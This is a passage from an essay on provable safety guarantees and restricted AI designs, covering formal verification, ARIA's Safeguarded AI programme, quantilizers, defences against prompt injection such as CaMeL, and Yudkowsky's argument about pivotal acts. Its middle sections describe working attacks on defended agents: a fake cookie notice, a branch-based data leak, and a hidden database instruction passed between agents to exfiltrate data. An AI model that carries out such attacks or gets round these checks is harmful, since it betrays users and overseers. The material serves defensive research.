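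The conclusion is also partly true by definition, since a guarantee in this sense is a proof. This does not show that a suitable proof exists, or that every system without one will fail. Dalrymple and colleagues present guaranteed safe AI as one approach to use alongside testing and other methods, and they accept that it may not be the only way to get a quantitative guarantee.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

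In the post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to check that the landing software contained no internal errors. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent of the risk. Dickson expects proofs about physical systems to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

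Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs, makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argues that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing the possible harms and asking directly whether each could happen.

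The best reply is that a world model can be correct without being exact. The grid's model is correct as long as wind power stays between 600 and 900 MW, even though it does not predict the wind. Defenders also point to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its engineers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. However, nobody proved a limit on the approximation's error, so the robot shows only that simple models can be useful.

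According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000 for each half-hour step, the grid's guarantee is about 95 per cent for a day but close to zero for a year. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year requires ε to be below about one in 1.7 million. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence from records alone, the engineers would need about 300 years of records without an error. They would need fewer records if they also used physics and data from other grids, but they would still have to estimate ε outside the proof. Testing the world model therefore has some of the same limits as testing the AI.

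Two of the paper's other replies are weaker. The first is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful, especially to regulators, but explicit assumptions can still be false. The second is that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a gatekeeper's model must cover every plan it might let through. The AI's predictions may also depend on weights that nobody can audit.

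#### Monitors and backup controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares the world model with what actually happens. If wind power fell to 590 MW, the monitor would hand control to the backup. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks this while the system runs. This answers some critics' objection that a system with a real guarantee would not need a monitor.

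A monitor helps only if the backup can still prevent harm when the monitor raises an alarm. In the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier therefore checks that the backup controller could still return the system to a safe state after the AI's next few steps, which is easier than checking lasting safety. For the grid, it would check that the gas plant can return to full power before the reserves run out. The proof then covers minutes instead of years, and each new step needs a new proof.

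#### DNA synthesis

The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires a physical simulation of the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

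Omohundro has replied that the proposal was for a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, and that the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. This is far easier, although the critics had not misread the 2023 paper, which does describe designs that are "provably safe for humans". With such a list, the proof covers the machine, and the safety of each sequence depends on the board's judgement. Researchers who want a new sequence must wait for approval.

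Other defenders suggest a conservative test. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so a verifier could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of those cells and reject any sequence that might allow entry. They admit that this test is currently too hard to carry out and would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It would miss DNA that lets bacteria produce a poison, since a poison can do harm without a virus.

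In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies more generally that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for a DNA machine, which engineers design, but it does not help with the human body.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson doubts that anyone could specify misinformation, because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Defenders largely concede this point. They consider natural language too open for the framework and do not propose it for chatbots, which are the most widely used AI systems.

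They do think that people can specify harm in narrower settings, by defining which states of a system are dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system may be easier to specify than its parts. For example, designers can require that a car never hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define recognising a pedestrian mathematically. They must still connect that rule to camera images, so the difficulty moves from the specification to the model of the sensors.

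A specification that only approximates harm can be exploited in the same way as an imperfect reward. A specification learned from human choices can also be wrong, even with unlimited data, because many preferences can explain the same choices.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts give different results. People would then need to judge only those cases, as Cedar's administrators do when they compare two policies. But AI systems can't yet reliably translate ordinary language into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that the formulas they produce are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a formula may give people false confidence.

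### Do the provable domains matter?

Advocates say guarantees are necessary because no amount of testing can show that general AI systems are safe. Critics complain that the examples advocates use to show that guarantees are feasible come instead from closed, well-understood domains such as power grids. Developers could use AI to write verified software instead of deploying general AI, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software would match machine learning at what it does best. He also thinks that users could turn any powerful tool into an agent with a simple loop.

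Advocates reply that narrow guarantees can reduce general risks. An AI that escapes its developers' control can do less damage if it can't break into power stations or water systems. Certificates could also help rivals cooperate, because each side could check a proof that the other had kept to an agreed limit rather than rely on trust. They would also need evidence that the proof applies to the machine actually in use. Dickson thinks that would take continuous physical inspections.

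The critics broadly accept that better software security would be valuable, but disagree about how much it would contribute to AI safety. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* supports both sides. It acknowledges that proofs leave a gap between the specification and the world, but it also describes a researcher working on containing untrustworthy AI who asked for a check on SSH, a standard program for secure remote login, because the researcher's "survival plan" relied on it heavily.

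Researchers' priorities have moved in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that methods for quantitative safety guarantees are not yet common or practical for the most advanced AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the security field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI may reduce the effort such proofs require. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page, summarises work on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, which is a much narrower question than whether anyone can prove an AI's actions harmless.

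### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on the framework since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning to train AI systems to use them, and applications. Its larger aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

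ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning track in 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills without special training. He had thought he would probably select no team. The AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest that he was right about the models, at least for software.

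The programme's new thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that the £18 million set aside for machine learning has gone to the tools instead. Ammann also reports that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

#### A language both expressive and tractable

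Much of the work on tools aims to produce a better modelling language. Engineers already have many specialised languages, such as differential equations for physical motion and Markov processes for random events. Modelling a power grid takes several at once, because software controls physical machines in unpredictable weather. ARIA wants one language in which people can define and combine the others. It should handle infinite and continuous sets of states, as well as uncertainty, whether or not the probabilities are known. The designers are basing it on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine.

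A language this general can describe arbitrary programs, so by Rice's theorem no verifier can answer every question about its models. In ARIA's approach, AI searches for a certificate and a small program checks it. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number, much like stored energy. If the number is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside a safe region, the system must reach that region, because the number can't keep falling forever. The checker only needs to examine one step from each state, not every possible future.

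For complicated systems, AI can train a neural network to serve as the function. The verifier then has to check that network, which is practical only if the network is small. ARIA therefore gives up the guarantee that the verifier will always reach an answer, but still guarantees that any certificate the verifier accepts is valid.

#### The turn to cybersecurity

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send signals that once travelled on dedicated wires. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components such as the seL4 kernel could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

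This choice avoids much of the modelling problem. A firewall's proof needs a model of computers and network messages, which people designed and documented, while a grid controller's proof also needs a model of weather, machines and customers. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. As of May 2026, the tools were fully funded, some of the money for applications was unallocated, and the thesis reported no completed demonstration.

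Ammann expects the remaining human work to concentrate on specifications and assumptions, and part of the budget pays for software that helps people examine them, for example by showing unexpected consequences of a rule. She also lists as an open question how much the programme can rely on the AI systems that will do most of the work. A proof checker can reject their invalid proofs, but they will also help write the world models and specifications, and no checker can verify that these match the world or what people want. The answer therefore depends on how well other methods of aligning AI continue to work.

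## When a limited system still does the job

We can judge whether a restricted system is useful enough for its task by asking four questions. Can it represent a solution at all? How much larger or slower is that solution than an unrestricted one? How much performance does the system lose in practice because of the restriction? Can its owner accept that loss if competitors run unrestricted systems?

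A limited system can be expressive enough in principle but still fall short in practice. Total programming languages can express almost every function anyone needs, but by Blum's theorem some functions require enormously long programs in them. For any continuous function, there is a network that approximates it and that a crude check can certify, but the certifiable networks found by training are much less accurate than ordinary networks.

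### Checking permissions and doing research

Checking permissions is easy on all four counts. Cedar handled its test applications with short policies and fast decisions, and a company that adopts it gives its competitors no obvious advantage. People also know in advance what Cedar leaves out, such as daily spending limits, and can decide whether they need it.

Open-ended research is difficult on all four counts. Nobody can list the functions a research system will have to compute, so nobody can show that a restricted language or network can compute them. A general-purpose language avoids that problem, but restricting the order of work can be just as limiting. Researchers choose the next experiment after seeing the last result. A system that must fix its plan before reading any data needs a branch for every result it might get, and with ten possible results per experiment, a plan for six experiments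 can have a million endings. Letting the system replan after each result avoids the branching, but then anything in the results can influence the plan, including text that an attacker put there.

The lost performance is also hard to measure, because no benchmark contains discoveries that nobody has made. Under MONA, the losses would include ideas like Move 37 that no overseer would approve in advance. Gwern's argument about competition also applies strongly to research, where coming second may be worth little.

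### Quantilizers

For one kind of restriction, the tradeoff between usefulness and safety is exact. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent takes any extreme action that its utility function overrates. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an AI told to cure cancer might lower cancer rates by giving people another terminal illness.

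Taylor's design starts from a trusted distribution of actions, γ, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

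Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million of the orders that the pump's human operators give exceeds the pressure limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 that ranks their possible orders by how fast they fill the pipe will exceed the limit at most one time in a thousand. The real figure could be that high, because the orders that fill the pipe fastest are also the most likely to exceed the limit.

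The bound holds even if nobody knows c, so it covers harms the designers never thought of. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same protection achieves higher expected utility. To guarantee the bound for every possible kind of harm, a method must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q, because that action alone might cause the harm. A method maximizes expected utility under this cap by giving the top-ranked actions the most probability it allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

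#### When the bound becomes useless

The factor 1/q also limits the benefit, since a quantilizer can make a good action at most 1/q times as likely. Suppose people produce a brilliant research plan once in a billion attempts and a catastrophic one once in a million. A quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find the brilliant plan reliably. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 1,000, which rules out nothing. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well and in which disasters are much rarer than good results.

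Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose it takes two unusual orders in a row to overfill the pipe, and operators give each one time in a thousand, so they give both about once in a million pairs. A quantilizer that draws each order separately with q = 0.001 could give both every time, because each may make up the entire top thousandth. Over n choices, the factor in the bound grows from 1/q to 1/qⁿ. Drawing the whole sequence at once brings it back to 1/q, but the quantilizer then selects only once per sequence and gains less from selection.

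The bound also depends on γ. If the designers learn γ from data and their model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a disastrous order when the true figure is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might give that order every time. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Six designs for agents that read untrusted text

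Most measurements of what a restriction costs come from agents built on language models. An agent that reads emails or web pages may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, an attack known as prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees against this while they depend on current language models. They recommend giving up the ability to do arbitrary tasks, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

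- **Action selector.** The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but cannot add another tool call.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and may return only something harmless, such as whether the document is an invoice.
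- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model handles the other's answers as named variables and never sees what is in them.
- **Code, then execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program, which calls tools and the quarantined model as it runs.
- **Context minimisation.** The system turns a customer's request into a database query and then deletes the request, so that its wording cannot talk the chatbot into a discount.

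### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as Bob's email address, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
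3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and passes the labels on to anything calculated from that value.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. It might refuse to send private data to someone who has no right to read it.

The first two steps guarantee what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add an action to the plan. The labels and policies add protection against misuse of the actions already in the plan.

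Because the plan's language leaves out arbitrary loops, a verifier can also check the plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a finite set of states and check rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a plan breaks a rule, the verifier returns a counterexample and the model tries to repair the plan. The translation lets a loop repeat any number of times, so the verifier can reject a safe plan.

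#### Gaps in the guarantee

An attacker can still choose among the branches of a plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The paper's extra checks, which compared the screenshot with the page's code and consulted a second model, could not reliably stop such attacks.

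The labels can also miss a leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that changes a variable only inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. If the branch does not run, CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. A later step can then email that value to anyone. Garby and colleagues built an alternative in Lean, with a computer-checked proof that it prevents leaks of this kind.

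The guarantee also does not carry over when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent trusted the request because it came from its user, and emailed the data to the outsider. Passing such data through a separate channel prevents this. Over 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9 per cent with no protection, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and zero with the extra channel. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any protection, so the attacks were probably too weak to show how well the designs protect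 against a determined attacker.

### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with corresponding attacks. Other researchers later reran the tests and got less favourable results, and much of the difference depends on whether the policy checks are on.

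Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policy checks, it completed 67 per cent of the runs with one model and 71 per cent with another. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 per cent with either model. No attack succeeded with the checks on, and only 5 of 622 succeeded without them. On this benchmark, separating planning from reading provided nearly all the security, and the policy checks cut the number of completed runs by almost half. In an adapted run reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a rival system, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

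Separating planning from reading lowers task completion even when no policies are applied. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so without an exact description of the output's format it has to guess, and it fails if it guesses wrong. Stronger models probably make fewer such mistakes, which would explain their smaller drop.

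The restriction also makes solutions larger, especially for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average about 4 branches and 5 tool calls. Their plans for computer use average 40 branches and 41 tool calls, and about half of each plan covers situations that do not arise in a given run. Of 109 tasks an unrestricted agent had solved, the restricted one solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The second figure applies only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The comparison is also a little unfair to the restricted agent, since the unrestricted one might not solve all 109 again.

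#### Letting the model read first

Other designs let the model read data before it decides what to do, and restrict the code it writes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes Elba, a system in which the model writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types record what each program may do. The compiler rejects any program that could exceed its permissions, and further checks remove privileges once a program has read untrusted data. To simulate the worst case, Zhou and colleagues forced parts of the agent to obey every injected instruction. The policies stopped all 735 attacks on each of four models, but they also blocked legitimate work.

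*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the language Scala in a similar way. Its system, TACIT, wraps secret data in a type that only side-effect-free functions can process, so the model's code can work on a secret but cannot print or send it. Without this wrapper, the weaker of the two models tested revealed secrets in 8 of 11 tasks where it was asked for them directly or under a false pretext. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything in 131 trials.

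| Restriction | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policy checks, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| Plan fixed before seeing the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer tasks already solved | 100% | 28% | Foerster and colleagues |
| Elba's policies, Claude Opus 4.7 | Messaging, under simulated attack | 71% | 48% | Zhou and colleagues |
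| Code in safe Scala, MiniMax M2.5 | Airline customer service | 58.4% | 61.0% | Odersky and colleagues |
| Code in safe Scala, MiniMax M2.5 | Fixing software bugs | 43.3% | 41.7% | Odersky and colleagues |

The Scala results show that writing in a restricted language doesn't have to make an agent worse. Odersky and colleagues think the compiler's error messages and precise types even helped. But the customer service and programming tests mainly measure how much using the language hurts performance, whereas Elba's policies and CaMeL's checks forbid things that some tasks require.

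One of the banking tasks is to read a file and pay the bill in it. The file is untrusted, so a strict policy refuses the payment. Garby and colleagues let their agent declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of data, and with GPT-5.2 it completed 75 per cent of the banking runs. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task of this kind, where the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. A rule based on the data's source cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file.

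A useful agent has to let untrusted text influence it and may have to disclose some data, so Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a weaker property than one that forbids both. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys injected instructions. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one would not. One way to achieve this is to permanently remove every tool an attacker could exploit as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction consists of a single tool call.

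#### Counting human approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that provable defences can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent, but they object that this usual measure compares a protected agent working unsupervised with an unprotected one that nobody should leave unsupervised. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the unprotected agent completes only 24 per cent of tasks without interruption if a person has to approve every consequential action. Their protected agent, which asks for approval only when it cannot show that an action complies with the policy, completes 59 per cent.

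By this measure, the restriction increases what an agent can do unattended. But this holds only if the owner is careful. Many people switch approvals off, and for them a protected agent just completes fewer tasks.

### Restricting only the part people must trust

TACIT leaves the language model unrestricted. Odersky and colleagues assume the model may be actively hostile, and they trust only the compiler, a small library, the software that runs the code and, if the task needs one, a local model that may read secrets. Proof checkers work the same way. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the idea to refunds and changes to orders. The model proposes an action, and a Lean program allows the action only if a formal policy permits it, given the account's current state and what has already happened. If the program refuses, the model can try again, or Lean can repair the action and prove that the new version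 complies.

Having a limited checker verify a powerful system's proposals is often the least restrictive way to use that system safely. The designers give up expressive power only in the checker and in the form of the proposals, and a stronger model can find better solutions without any change to the checker. This approach suits tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find, such as a proof, or a train timetable in which no two trains may use the same track at once.

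The strategy fails when nobody can easily check an answer. TACIT can guarantee that a summary of confidential contracts does not leak, but not that the summary is accurate, and Odersky and colleagues say they do not attempt to ensure correctness. The only full check of a research proposal may be to spend two years carrying it out. People then have to rely on a fallible judge, and a powerful system gives the judge many more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a system produces 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and the judge accepts every good one and 1 per cent of the bad ones. Only 10 of the roughly 110 accepted proposals are good. If the system is trying to get bad proposals accepted, the proportion of good ones could be much lower.

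Some parts of a research project can be checked, however, such as proofs, programs, and predictions that an experiment can test within a day. People can use an untrusted system for these parts, but they still have to judge for themselves which questions are worth asking and whether the checked pieces together answer them.

### Yudkowsky's argument about weak systems

Even a restricted system that does its own job well may not make the world safer if other people build dangerous ones. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022 in a list of reasons for pessimism, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. It has four main premises:

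1. Somebody will eventually build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because there is no visible way for everyone to agree to work only on safe, weak systems.
2. The first serious failure with such a system will be fatal, so people cannot learn from it and try again.
3. Preventing this requires a "pivotal act", which *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains as an action that is difficult to carry out but greatly reduces the risk to humanity's survival. Here, it would have to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.
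4. Such an act takes a great deal of power, and a system with that much power is not safe merely because of its limits.

He concludes that no AI weak enough to be safe can end the danger, so somebody must make a powerful one safe on the first attempt. He supports the fourth premise by pointing out that nobody has named a suitable "weak pivotal act", which would be something that a harmless AI could do but that people cannot do now without one.

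Critics often reply that failing to find an example does not prove that none exists, which is fair but doesn't help a developer plan. A more substantial objection is to the third premise. On this view, large changes in history have rarely come from a single decisive act, and many smaller steps, such as regulation, better-defended infrastructure and slower development, might together reduce the danger enough. Restricted systems can contribute to some of these, as the proofs for widely used software libraries show. Defenders of the argument answer that gradual progress would still have to stop the first dangerous system, wherever somebody builds it.

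The first premise depends on politics. If governments could require every powerful AI to work behind a gatekeeper, restricted systems would not have to outperform unrestricted ones. The team running ARIA's programme has already become less hopeful that governments will agree to this.

The fourth premise equates safety with weakness, but several of the designs above separate them. A system that can only submit proofs to a checker can still be very capable, and people can use its results without trusting it. This answers Yudkowsky only if people can check the decisive work. They can largely check improvements to software security, but they can't verify a plan for stopping every other developer in the world before acting on it, because its success depends on how people and governments react.
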